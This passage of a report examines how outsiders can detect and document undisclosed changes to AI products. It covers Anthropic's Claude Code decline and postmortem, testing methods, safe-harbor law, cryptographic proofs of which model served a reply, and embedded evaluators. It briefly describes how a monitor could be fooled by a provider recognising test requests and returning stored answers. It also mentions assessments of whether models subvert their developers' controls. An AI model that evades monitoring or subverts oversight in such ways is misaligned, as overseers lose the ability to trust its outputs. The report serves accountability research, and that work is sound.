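| April 16 | Instruction to keep replies short | April 20 | 4 days | None in the changelog |

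Users accused Anthropic of making these changes silently. Fortune (2026) also wrote that the company had lowered the effort setting "quietly", and reported its reply that the changelog listed the change. Anthropic is right about the effort setting. It showed users a dialog, and Cherny discussed the setting in a public post on March 6, which the company pointed out to Axios (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026). But the notice did not reach everyone. One user replied to Cherny that he had learned of the new default only after his results got much worse, and that he had lost about a day's work.

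The accusation fits the other two changes better. The changelog entries for March 26 and April 16 list dozens of items but include neither change. The April 10 entry omits the fix for the clearing bug. The April 7 entry lists a return to high default effort for Team, Enterprise, cloud and API-key users, but omits Max subscribers, whom Anthropic had named when it lowered the setting. Anthropic later wrote that it had reversed that decision on April 7 and that all users now had high effort or above.

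Anthropic's account also shifted. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied nothing was wrong. Many users suspected that it was short of computing power. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the faults had specific technical causes. In the postmortem, it wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That may be true of the models, but it made medium effort the default because replies came much faster, even though medium had scored slightly lower than high in its own tests.

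### Which claims held up

| Claim by Laurenzo or Vanik | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Claude Code got worse in March | Anthropic confirmed this for some users |
| Claude was reasoning less | Partly confirmed: Anthropic had lowered the default, and Cherny found turns with no reasoning |
| Hiding the thinking text coincided "precisely" with the decline | Not confirmed: by Vanik's own figures, most of the decline came first |
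| Anthropic varied the amount of reasoning with server load | Not confirmed: the hourly figures are noisy, and one peak rests on 13 blocks |
| Subscribers got a worse product than API customers | Partly confirmed: the API was unaffected, but people using Claude Code with an API key also got the lower default |

The dates in the audit do not match the three changes that Anthropic identified as causes, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* judged that the symptoms aligned closely with them. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the next week, before any of the three changes, and roughly four fifths of the total fall had happened by early March. The clearing bug arrived in the last week of the data, and the length instruction came two weeks after the data ended.

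Even the March 4 change may not have affected these logs. Vanik told bcherny that he was getting poor results with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking off. If he had used those settings all along, the lower default would not have applied to him. The report's estimates of thinking length are consistent with this, at about 560 characters in the first days of March and about 600 after March 12.

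Opus 4.6 itself is a more likely cause of the February drop. If Vanik switched to it at launch, an older model did much of the work in his "good" period, and the headline comparison is largely between two models with different names. Sorting the sessions by model would have tested this. The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so Cherny's most specific lead remains publicly unresolved.

Hidden thinking complicated the analysis in a less obvious way than Cherny suggested. The report used the signatures to estimate reasoning, so it did not treat missing text as missing thought. But nobody outside Anthropic could check whether signatures still tracked the reasoning once the text had disappeared. Cherny's reply also implies that the text users had seen was a summary, which is itself an indirect measure of the reasoning. The text disappeared between March 5 and 12, just after the default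 changed, so any before-and-after comparison split at March 8 would seem to implicate both changes.

The disappearance of the text is the best-documented change in the report. The share of blocks with hidden text rose from 1.5% on March 5 to 25% on March 7, 58% on March 8 and 100% by March 12, which looks like a staged release. Anthropic's changelog listed what appears to be the same change on April 1, almost three weeks after it was complete in Vanik's logs.

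Saved copies of requests could have revealed all three changes in the postmortem, because Claude Code sent the effort level to the API as a setting, told the API to discard old reasoning, and supplied the system prompt. Running test tasks daily would have worked less well, at least for detecting the length instruction added to the system prompt. That instruction caused a 3% drop, and detecting a drop of that size, say from 90% to 87%, takes about 1,770 runs before the change and another 1,770 after it. A firm running 20 tasks a day would have had 80 runs in the four days before Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Saved requests would also settle a Reddit user's claim, repeated by InfoQ, that the brevity instructions stayed in the prompt after April 20.

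Testing would have found the clearing bug more easily, but only if someone had thought to test idle sessions. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case. Willison had 11 open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in fresh ones. Customers' logs record habits like this, which a provider's tests may miss. Anthropic's staff were also partly using a different build of the tool, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug from them.

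Nolan also reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality, according to its chief executive. The firm tracked defects, security problems and completed tasks. Without the baseline, number of tasks or dates, readers cannot tell which change the firm measured, if any.

### The faults of August 2025

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a similar incident seven months earlier, caused by faults in Anthropic's servers instead of in Claude Code. One bug sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Another corrupted the output of three models, and a third, in the software that prepares models for Google's chips, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Unlike the faults in Claude Code, these bugs also affected API customers.

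According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the routing bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5, until a change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Suppose that a customer's test tasks normally pass 90% of the time and that every misrouted one fails. Detecting the bug would take about 107 runs on each side of the change at the 16% rate but about 28,000 at 0.8%, so hardly any customer could have caught it in its first three weeks.

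Each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware, so customers who compared their results would have disagreed about what was wrong. In its public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* adds that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations in more places. The following spring, its evaluations fell short again, and customers again noticed the problems early.

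### People without logs

Vanik knew what good work looked like, had thousands of earlier examples on his disk, and lost time whenever Claude fell short. Thousands of other programmers were in the same position and complained in public. Even so, a consultant quoted by LeadDev pointed out that about seven weeks passed between the first change and the postmortem, a delay that also affects how much a provider has to fear being exposed.

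A programmer whose code stops working after a model change finds out the same day. But someone who tells a chatbot that they haven't slept in four days and don't see the point of carrying on probably doesn't know that last month's reply would have included a crisis line's number. They may never have another conversation on the subject to compare it with, and they might even prefer a shorter, warmer reply without the number.

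Organizations that offer chatbots to the public could keep the missing baseline of how a model behaved before a change. A university's counseling service could count each week how many replies to messages about self-harm named a crisis line, and a large fall would show up within a few dozen messages. But such a service would often use the API with its own system prompt, so its logs would not show a change made only in the provider's app.

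For the app, users would have to combine their own conversations. The SyFI TraceLab pool collects sanitized rows from contributors containing tool names, token counts and timings. These can show that a coding tool has stopped reading files, but not that a reply no longer includes a phone number. Counting crisis referrals requires the text of the conversations, which few people would share. A script that counted referrals on each user's own computer and shared only the totals might avoid this problem.

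## Turning a measured difference into a documented finding

An alarm from a logprob monitor, a weekly test or a customer's logs shows only that two sets of outputs differ. Suppose a weekly test of a chatbot app finds that the share of replies naming a crisis line has fallen from 90% to 70%. Before a journalist can report that the provider weakened a protection, someone has to rule out more ordinary explanations, and do so quickly, because the provider may change the app again within days.

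### From alarm to claim

1. Save each reply in full, with the exact time, the account and plan, the model name returned and any conversation identifier, and give a copy to a third party. Identifiers let the provider look up what its servers did. Exact times matter when a claim links a change to an event. Dai and colleagues dated each AI Watchman reply by when its batch finished, and a full round took about ten days. This makes it hard to line up GPT-5's abortion refusals, dated September 2, 2025, with a Texas bill that passed on September 3.
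2. Rerun the test within days, including the control prompts and the unchanging open-weight model. Metaxa and Engler advise sending each prompt 15 to 25 times. Twenty repeats can distinguish a 90% rate from a 40% rate on one prompt, but not 90% from 80%, so a claim about crisis messages in general still needs many prompts.
3. Have a second party repeat the test from other accounts, preferably in another city. Give them the prompts and scoring rules but not the result.
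4. Send the same prompts through the app and the API, to narrow down which layer changed.
5. Search the provider's release notes, status page, behavior documents and staff posts, and keep a list of the places searched. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, recalls that one of the seemingly undisclosed changes his team detected, Together AI's replacement of a Mistral model, turned out to have a public announcement.
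6. Put specific questions to the provider, such as "Between June 2 and June 9, did you change the system prompt, router, model or filters that handle messages about suicide?" A company that had edited only the system prompt could truthfully deny changing "the model". Finish the main round of testing before asking, because the provider may restore the behavior, and keep testing afterward to see whether it does. Do not treat silence as confirmation.
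7. Word the claim no more strongly than the evidence allows.

### Finding the layer

If the crisis number appears less often in the app's responses but just as often in the API's, the cause is probably something the app adds, such as its system prompt, router, harness or filters. If it appears less often in both, a change to the model or a shared filter is more likely. Either conclusion requires earlier results from both the app and the API, because the two often differ even when nothing has changed.

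Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) show in *Dual Standards* how hard it is to do the comparison well. They sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both routes during one week in October 2025. They used the same location and opening instruction, started a new conversation each time and cleared cookies between statements. Their automated browser could not post messages to the apps, so they pasted the messages in by hand.

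The scorers disagreed widely. For ChatGPT, the human raters judged the app more restrictive than the API on 3 statements and less restrictive on 1. GPT-4o judged it more restrictive on 18 and less on 13, and Claude Haiku 4.5 more on 78 and less on 5. All three found the app more restrictive overall, but the size of the gap depended almost entirely on the scorer. For Gemini, a separately trained classifier found the reverse, labeling 89% of API replies and 78% of app replies as restricted. The researchers also collected only one reply per statement from each route, so they could not separate a difference between the routes from random variation. Counting something concrete, such as whether a reply contains a phone number, would avoid the first problem, and repeating each prompt would avoid the second.

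The form of a refusal can also help identify which part of the system produced it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that outsiders struggle to tell whether a filter caught the user's message, the model declined, or the interface cut off the reply. A fixed error code suggests a filter, while a refusal tailored to the request suggests the model.

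### Rival explanations

| Explanation | Check that separates it from the others |
|---|---|
| Chance | A new wave of the same size returns to the old rate |
| Staged rollout | New accounts tested on the same day split into two groups, and the affected share grows over the following days |
| Account personalization | Only the long-used test account shows the drop; new accounts with memory off do not |
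| Infrastructure fault | Unrelated control prompts also go wrong, sometimes with errors or garbled text, and later recover |
| Changed test | The drop disappears when the investigator rescores the old replies, or also appears in the unchanging open-weight model |
| New model behind an alias | The returned model name changes, or the old snapshot still produces the old rate |
| Deliberate policy | No outside test is enough; a matching edit to a prompt or behavior document helps, but proof requires internal records or an admission |

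Some causes of a measured difference can look alike at first. In August 2025, a routing bug at Anthropic sent a varying share of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which for a while would have resembled a staged rollout. A successful rollout would have left everyone on the new version, but the bug's effects ended when Anthropic fixed it. Faults and maintenance can also alter replies without anyone deciding to change the model's behavior. In their paper on border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues list the chips used, the version of the software running them and compiler settings among the possible causes.

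More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, a provider may point an alias at a new model that it has deliberately trained to give fewer warnings. The returned model name would show that the model is new but not why it gives fewer warnings.

### Two monitors, one model

In summer 2025, two research groups monitored GPT-4.1 and got different results. AI Watchman, which asks models to repeat Wikipedia pages, recorded refusals on Israel's global image rising from 20% to 60% between August 18 and September 1, and refusals on abortion rising to 30% a week later. Chauvin and colleagues tracked logprobs every hour and flagged no change on any of the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored.

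The dates almost certainly overlap. Chauvin and colleagues plotted two weeks of GPT-4.1's logprobs from August 2025, and they tracked their OpenAI endpoints for more than four months on average. They also recorded, to within an hour, when OpenAI stopped accepting one-token requests for GPT-4.1 models through the gateway OpenRouter on September 24, which suggests they were still querying those models then.

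The two groups used the model differently, however. Dai and colleagues sent whole encyclopedia articles through OpenAI's Batch API, a cheaper service for bulk jobs, while Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" in ordinary requests. Four explanations could account for the different results.

One possible explanation is a separate filter that acts on articles about Israel but ignores the letter "x". The evidence for this is poor. OpenAI's public moderation endpoint flagged 89 entries on August 18 and 90 on September 1, so the endpoint had hardly changed. GPT-4.1 also refused in ordinary sentences, while GPT-5 sometimes returned a fixed error message. But OpenAI could have used a different filter that adds instructions to the user's prompt, a technique that Metaxa and Engler describe in some safety tools. Such a filter would produce refusals in ordinary sentences, and outsiders could not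 rule it out.

Alternatively, OpenAI may have changed how it handled batch jobs but not ordinary requests. Neither group sent the same prompt by both routes, so there is no evidence for or against this. Sending ten Israel pages 20 times each would have cost about $3.50 at AI Watchman's batch prices, and somewhat more as ordinary requests.

The logprob alarm may also have been too insensitive. To trigger it, a shift had to be far above an endpoint's usual variation and also change the logprobs of the listed tokens by more than 1.0 on average, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The method detected a single step of retraining in laboratory tests, but those tests did not use this threshold. A light retraining that made GPT-4.1 more cautious about a few subjects could easily have gone unnoticed. In one small model, 16 steps of LoRA, a light form of retraining, moved the weights less than a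 thousandth as much as 16 steps of ordinary retraining.

Chauvin and colleagues could check this with the hourly data they already have. They could compare the week before August 18 with the week after September 1, using their more sensitive permutation test, and then see whether other pairs of weeks differ just as much.

The last explanation is a false positive from AI Watchman. If the Israel topic had ten pages in both waves, refusals rose from two pages to six. If four borderline pages changed, and each was equally likely to change in either direction, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. AI Watchman tracked 421 topics, and GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent results on 173 pages over just three waves, so a swing this large in one topic is not very surprising. GPT-4.1's overall refusal rate also rose, from 3.6% to 5.1%, though the August 18 wave was incomplete.

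The increase in refusals on the Israel pages seems slightly more likely to be a false positive than a real change, mainly because nobody reran those pages. The abortion refusals are harder to dismiss, since GPT-4.1 refused some of those pages in most or all of 100 reruns. Those refusals could reflect a narrow change that the logprob alarm missed, or they could already have been common in August. The two monitors' results are therefore compatible. They support saying that GPT-4.1 refused a larger share of the Israel pages on September 1 than on August 18, but not that OpenAI tightened its policy on Israel.

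### How much to claim

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The outputs differed | Saved replies from both dates and a two-sample test with a cutoff chosen in advance |
| The app gives crisis numbers less often | Repeated waves, stable scoring and replication from other accounts |
| The provider's system changed | Replicated results, with controls that rule out chance, the test and the account |
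| A particular layer changed | Earlier and later results from both app and API, backed by a verified prompt or the provider's confirmation |
| The provider did not disclose the change | Dated copies of its public notices, a list of the places searched and a request for comment |
| Users lost protection | Expert judgment that the affected messages needed the behavior and that nothing equivalent replaced it |
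| The company knowingly withdrew a protection | Internal records, testimony or an admission showing that decision-makers expected the loss |

An investigator can establish some of these claims without the others. Clinicians might show that users lost protection even if nobody knows which layer changed. Evidence that the system prompt changed does not show that the change harmed anyone.

Researchers with careful methods can still overstate their conclusions. Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that providers "implement systematically different content moderation policies" in their apps and APIs, but they acknowledge in their limitations section that they cannot tell whether the differences came from deliberate policy, technical constraints or something else. It would have been safer to say that the app's replies were more restrictive, and even that claim would have needed a note about how much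 the scorers disagreed.

For the invented crisis-line case, a publishable version might read: "In 200 test conversations on June 9, the app named a crisis line in 70% of replies, down from 90% in May. A second team got similar results from its own accounts. The company did not mention a change in its release notes, status page or behavior guidelines, and did not answer questions about one." Readers can check every part of this, and none of it depends on guessing the company's motives.

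### Why intent is so hard to show

Three companies could cause the same drop from 90% to 70%. One decides that crisis hotline numbers annoy users and tells its model to give fewer. Another adds an instruction to keep replies short, sees in its own tests that crisis numbers become rarer, and goes ahead anyway. A third adds the same instruction without testing its effect on crisis messages. The replies could be identical in all three cases, so outside testers can't tell the companies apart from the replies alone.

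They differ in what their staff knew and when, which would appear in test results, launch reviews and messages from before the release. Companies sometimes reveal this themselves. Anthropic later wrote about its own tests, so outsiders know that it accepted slightly lower scores in exchange for faster replies when it reduced Claude Code's default effort. Public documents rarely go that far. The Raine family's lawyers tried to infer intent from successive editions of OpenAI's guidelines, but the texts alone could not show what OpenAI's staff expected the changes to do.

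Investigators can create some evidence that a provider knew about a problem by telling the provider about it. If they send their results on June 12 and the crisis number is still missing in September, they can report that the company was told three months earlier. This makes ignorance a much weaker excuse for leaving the number out, though it does not show that the company meant to remove it.

### Terms of service and safe harbor

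Providers' terms make tests easiest to automate through the API, where the results reveal least about what app users see. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit automated access to its services except with an API key or explicit permission. A script that sends 200 crisis messages through the Claude app without permission would break that rule, but sending them through the API would not. OpenAI's business terms allow customers to extract data only as permitted through its APIs. Its terms for education customers also prohibit using a program to extract output and bypassing safety measures. Checking whether a reply includes a crisis number doesn't bypass safety measures, but testing whether a trick defeats the self-harm safeguards might.

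An investigator who breaks these terms risks a suspended account or a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues report that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They also found that fear of suspension pushes researchers toward safer and less important subjects. Suspension alone can damage a repeated test, because it interrupts the series and a replacement account may not be comparable.

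Researchers have proposed that AI companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith researchers from legal action if they follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension. To keep people from misusing these protections, companies could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which researchers qualify, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. The researchers behind the proposal consider existing access programs inadequate, partly because companies can favor people whose views they like. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, noting that Congress already encourages protections for security research but not for AI safety research.

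US law only partly protects researchers who test AI models. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would stop bringing criminal charges over good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. The policy covers testing for security flaws, and a crisis hotline number missing from a model's answer isn't obviously a security flaw. The policy also limits only prosecutors, so a company could still sue a researcher or close their account. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which connects businesses with security researchers, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

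HackerOne (2026) introduced a voluntary safe harbor for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and to support researchers if third parties bring claims. HackerOne did not mention protection from account suspension, which Longpre and colleagues had treated as equally important. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. If OpenAI adopted it, a researcher testing an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud might need a separate promise from Microsoft.

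HackerOne named Anthropic as a customer in its announcement, but not as an adopter of the safe harbor. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. Anthropic's disclosure policy for security flaws bars researchers from revealing a flaw to third parties or the public without notice from the company. The company says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. That is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but a delay would be harder to justify if the finding were that Anthropic itself had removed a protection.

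In August 2026, Metaxa and Engler were still calling on legislators to pass safe-harbor protections for AI monitoring. They warn that the more hostile AI companies might use the courts to deter such work, as some social media companies have already tried to do, and they urge universities to prepare to defend their researchers. Until such a law exists, investigators who want to automate tests of an app should first get legal advice or the provider's written permission, though asking for permission alerts the provider to the monitoring.

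## Evidence that needs the provider's cooperation

An investigator with full permission to test an app still has only its replies as evidence. The provider could supply better evidence by returning the probabilities behind each reply, proving which model wrote it, or letting outsiders read its internal records. Apart from what the law requires, providers decide how much of this to offer, as they do with system prompts.

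### Logprobs

Logprobs are the easiest evidence for a provider to supply, because the model already computes them. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that 164 of 710 OpenRouter endpoints (23%) returned them, including those for every available xAI model and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. Most providers that returned logprobs gave them for the 20 most likely tokens, but xAI gave eight, and Fireworks and Azure gave five.

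Providers have some reason to withhold logprobs, because researchers have used them to reconstruct prompts and to work out parts of a closed model's design and one layer of its weights.

Access can also shrink without warning. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models stopped accepting requests for a single output token through OpenRouter. The error message gave a minimum of 16 output tokens but no reason, and the same requests still worked on OpenAI's own API. Chauvin and colleagues mention the change while discussing how a provider might obstruct monitoring, but don't claim that OpenAI intended to do so.

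If OpenAI did mean to, the change achieved little. At the prices the researchers used, requesting 16 tokens instead of one raises the annual cost of hourly monitoring from $0.14 to about $1.72. OpenRouter may instead have moved its traffic from an older interface to OpenAI's newer Responses API, since the error message refers to "max_output_tokens", a setting in that API. Only the two companies could confirm this.

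A monitor that reads only the first token can miss some changes, even with full access to logprobs. A provider could shorten replies by making the model more likely to stop, which might cut off a crisis hotline number at the end without affecting the first token. It could also recognize the monitor's requests and return stored answers. Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught doing this would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

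### Committing to a model

With a cryptographic hash, a provider could show directly that its model had or had not changed. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single one of a model's billions of weights produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backward from the string to the weights. A provider could use hashes as follows:

1. Hash the weights and the system prompt separately, so that outsiders can see which of them changed. If the prompt is a template, hash it with the blanks unfilled, or the hash will change whenever the date does.
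2. Publish both hashes in a public log that nobody can edit afterward, like the logs that browsers use to check websites' security certificates. The log fixes the date and shows everyone the same entry.
3. Attach an attestation to each reply, which is evidence that the model and prompt with those hashes produced this reply to this request.
4. Let the customer's software check the attestation and compare the hashes with the previous day's.

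Anyone with an exact leaked copy of the system prompt could hash it and check whether the hash matched the log. A provider that wanted to prevent this could add a secret random number to the prompt before hashing it.

The first two steps take very little effort, but they prove little on their own. Outsiders cannot recompute the hash of weights they don't have, and a provider could log the hash of its best model while serving a cheaper one. The attestation therefore has to show that the model being served matches the logged hash.

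### Hardware, proofs and approximate hashes

| Method | What the checker has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | The chip maker, and that nobody has tampered with the machine | Usually a small slowdown |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the checking software | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time of an ordinary reply, in a 2026 prototype |
| Locality-sensitive hash | Whoever holds the weights and reruns the request | Low for the provider, but the checker has to run the model |

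A secure processor measures the software and weights it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. Nvidia sells data-center chips that can do this. But the provider usually controls the machine, or rents it from a company that does, and physical access makes the chip easier to attack.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove, without revealing the weights or relying on the chip, that a particular model computed a reply. For years this was far too slow for a chatbot. Chauvin and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a 2025 preprint reported 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one processor core. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presented a version of DeepSeek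 whose proofs were constant in size and needed no trusted setup, in which somebody generates secret numbers and everyone else has to trust that they were destroyed.

In November 2026 Anthropic and academic collaborators released a much faster prototype called FlashProve, described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is nearly 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on a customer's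 computer.

Proving every reply would still take far too much computing, but a provider could prove a sample. If an auditor picked one reply in a thousand after the provider had sent them all, proofs that take 72 times the usual GPU time would add about 7% to the provider's computing. The provider would not know in advance which replies the auditor would pick, so it couldn't safely cheat on any of them.

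If the provider secretly sent 1% of a million daily requests to a cheaper model, the chance that a thousand checks would miss all of them is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. Sampling works less well against a narrow change. If the provider switched models only for messages about suicide, and these made up 0.1% of its traffic, a day's thousand checks would miss the switch 37% of the time. The auditor could sample those messages more heavily, but would first have to identify them, which raises a privacy problem.

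Zero-knowledge proofs also have practical limits. Anthropic cautions that FlashProve's paper, its formally verified protocol and the code that runs may not match exactly. The start-up Attestable, which launched a similar service in August 2026, said its system was limited to 16,000 tokens and rounded some of the model's numbers to integers. The token limit would exclude many long conversations, where safeguards can weaken. Because of the rounding, the model may not behave exactly the same with the proof as without it.

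Locality-sensitive hashing requires less computation. It gives similar results for similar inputs, so it can be used to check the numbers inside a running model even though rounding on busy servers changes them slightly from run to run. An ordinary hash would be useless for this. With TOPLOC, a 2025 method, the provider sends a locality-sensitive hash of these numbers along with the reply. A checker who has the weights reruns the request and tests whether the results are close enough. Chauvin and colleagues say TOPLOC greatly reduces the provider's overhead. But only the provider, or an auditor it trusts with the weights, could check GPT, Claude or Gemini this way.

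Services that already hide customers' prompts by splitting the computation among several computers can use the same protection to check the model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes this approach. On a single pass through a 7-billion-weight Llama model, one version ran about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method then available, but its guarantees are weaker.

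### What a valid proof leaves out

Suppose a chat app attaches a valid proof to every reply. In May, a filter detects messages about suicide and displays a card with a crisis hotline number below the model's text. In June, the provider makes the filter less sensitive, and the card disappears from a third of those conversations. The weights and the system prompt are the same as before, so the hashes still match and every proof is valid despite the change.

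The attestation would reveal some other changes. If a router sent the message to a different model, the attestation would contain a different hash. If the harness cut the line about four sleepless nights, the proof would correctly show that the model answered the shortened conversation. The user would notice the cut only if the attestation also included the exact text the model received.

A provider could also commit to its filters, router and harness, but it would have to prove that each ran as promised. Leon Staufer led the latest AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 AI agents. He said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that behavior critical to safety emerges from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its underlying model. The developers of 23 of the 30 agents had published no third-party test results.

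An unchanged hash also doesn't mean a model is safe. If a model named a crisis line in only 10% of replies in May, the same model will probably do no better in June. A new hash, like a statistical alarm, doesn't show whether the model now protects users better or worse.

Hashes and attestations would still help investigators. Anyone watching the log could start testing on the day the weights or prompt changed, instead of waiting for a statistical alarm. An investigator could also prove that they tested the same model customers were using, which Pogorelec notes outside evaluators can't currently confirm.

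### Assessors inside the companies

Cryptography cannot reveal who approved a change or what the company's tests showed beforehand. Finding that out requires reading internal records and talking to staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, so testing only the finished model misses them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began giving outside assessors some access of this kind.

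On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Сизов (2026) reported the terms in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

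METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, but the review was based on a single company report.

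Deeper access came with heavier redaction. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR stated that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing, but they must trust METR's judgment of it.

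People disagree about how much trust METR deserves. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The consulting firm Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a more obvious conflict of interest because Anthropic pays it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

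OpenAI took a narrower approach. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on November 16, 2026, names four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement and the assessors' statements.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
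| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second study of its monitoring is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |

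OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

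The nonprofit Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and that OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused.

Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access does not meet that description. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak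 to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

### Whether assessors would notice a quiet reversal

OpenAI's assessors do not appear to be responsible for reviewing routine product changes. The company says the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", but a new system prompt for ChatGPT or a less sensitive self-harm filter affects the public after training is over. Transluce comes closest to covering such changes, because it will study released models and OpenAI's tests for manipulation, but its announcement does not mention crisis referrals or changes to the app.

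METR's role at Anthropic is less clearly limited. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that embedded evaluators should verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, and should report incidents. This could cover the breach of a promise, such as Anthropic's pledge never to send Claude a reminder that reduces its restrictions, but probably not the removal of a protection that Anthropic had never promised to keep. METR's researchers might come across such a change in the company's internal tools, but the announced terms don't require them to look for one.

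A modest extension of these arrangements would help outside investigators more than proofs for every reply. The provider could log a dated hash of each change to its prompts, router settings and filters, and keep the details private. If outsiders found that crisis referrals had fallen between June 2 and June 9, an assessor could open that week's entries, check them against the hashes, and read the tests and approvals for each change. The assessor could report whether the company had known that referrals would fall, without publishing the filter's settings. The provider could still leave a change out of the log, so the assessor would also need access to the systems that deploy changes.

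## Legal duties to disclose changes

Embedded assessors see only what a provider has agreed to show them. Legislators can require disclosure, but the main AI transparency laws mostly concern disasters, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Under these laws, a provider may have to publish changes to its plan for preventing disasters, but not changes to how its chatbot answers someone who mentions suicide. A California law on companion chatbots and general consumer-protection law come closer to regulating such answers.

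### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

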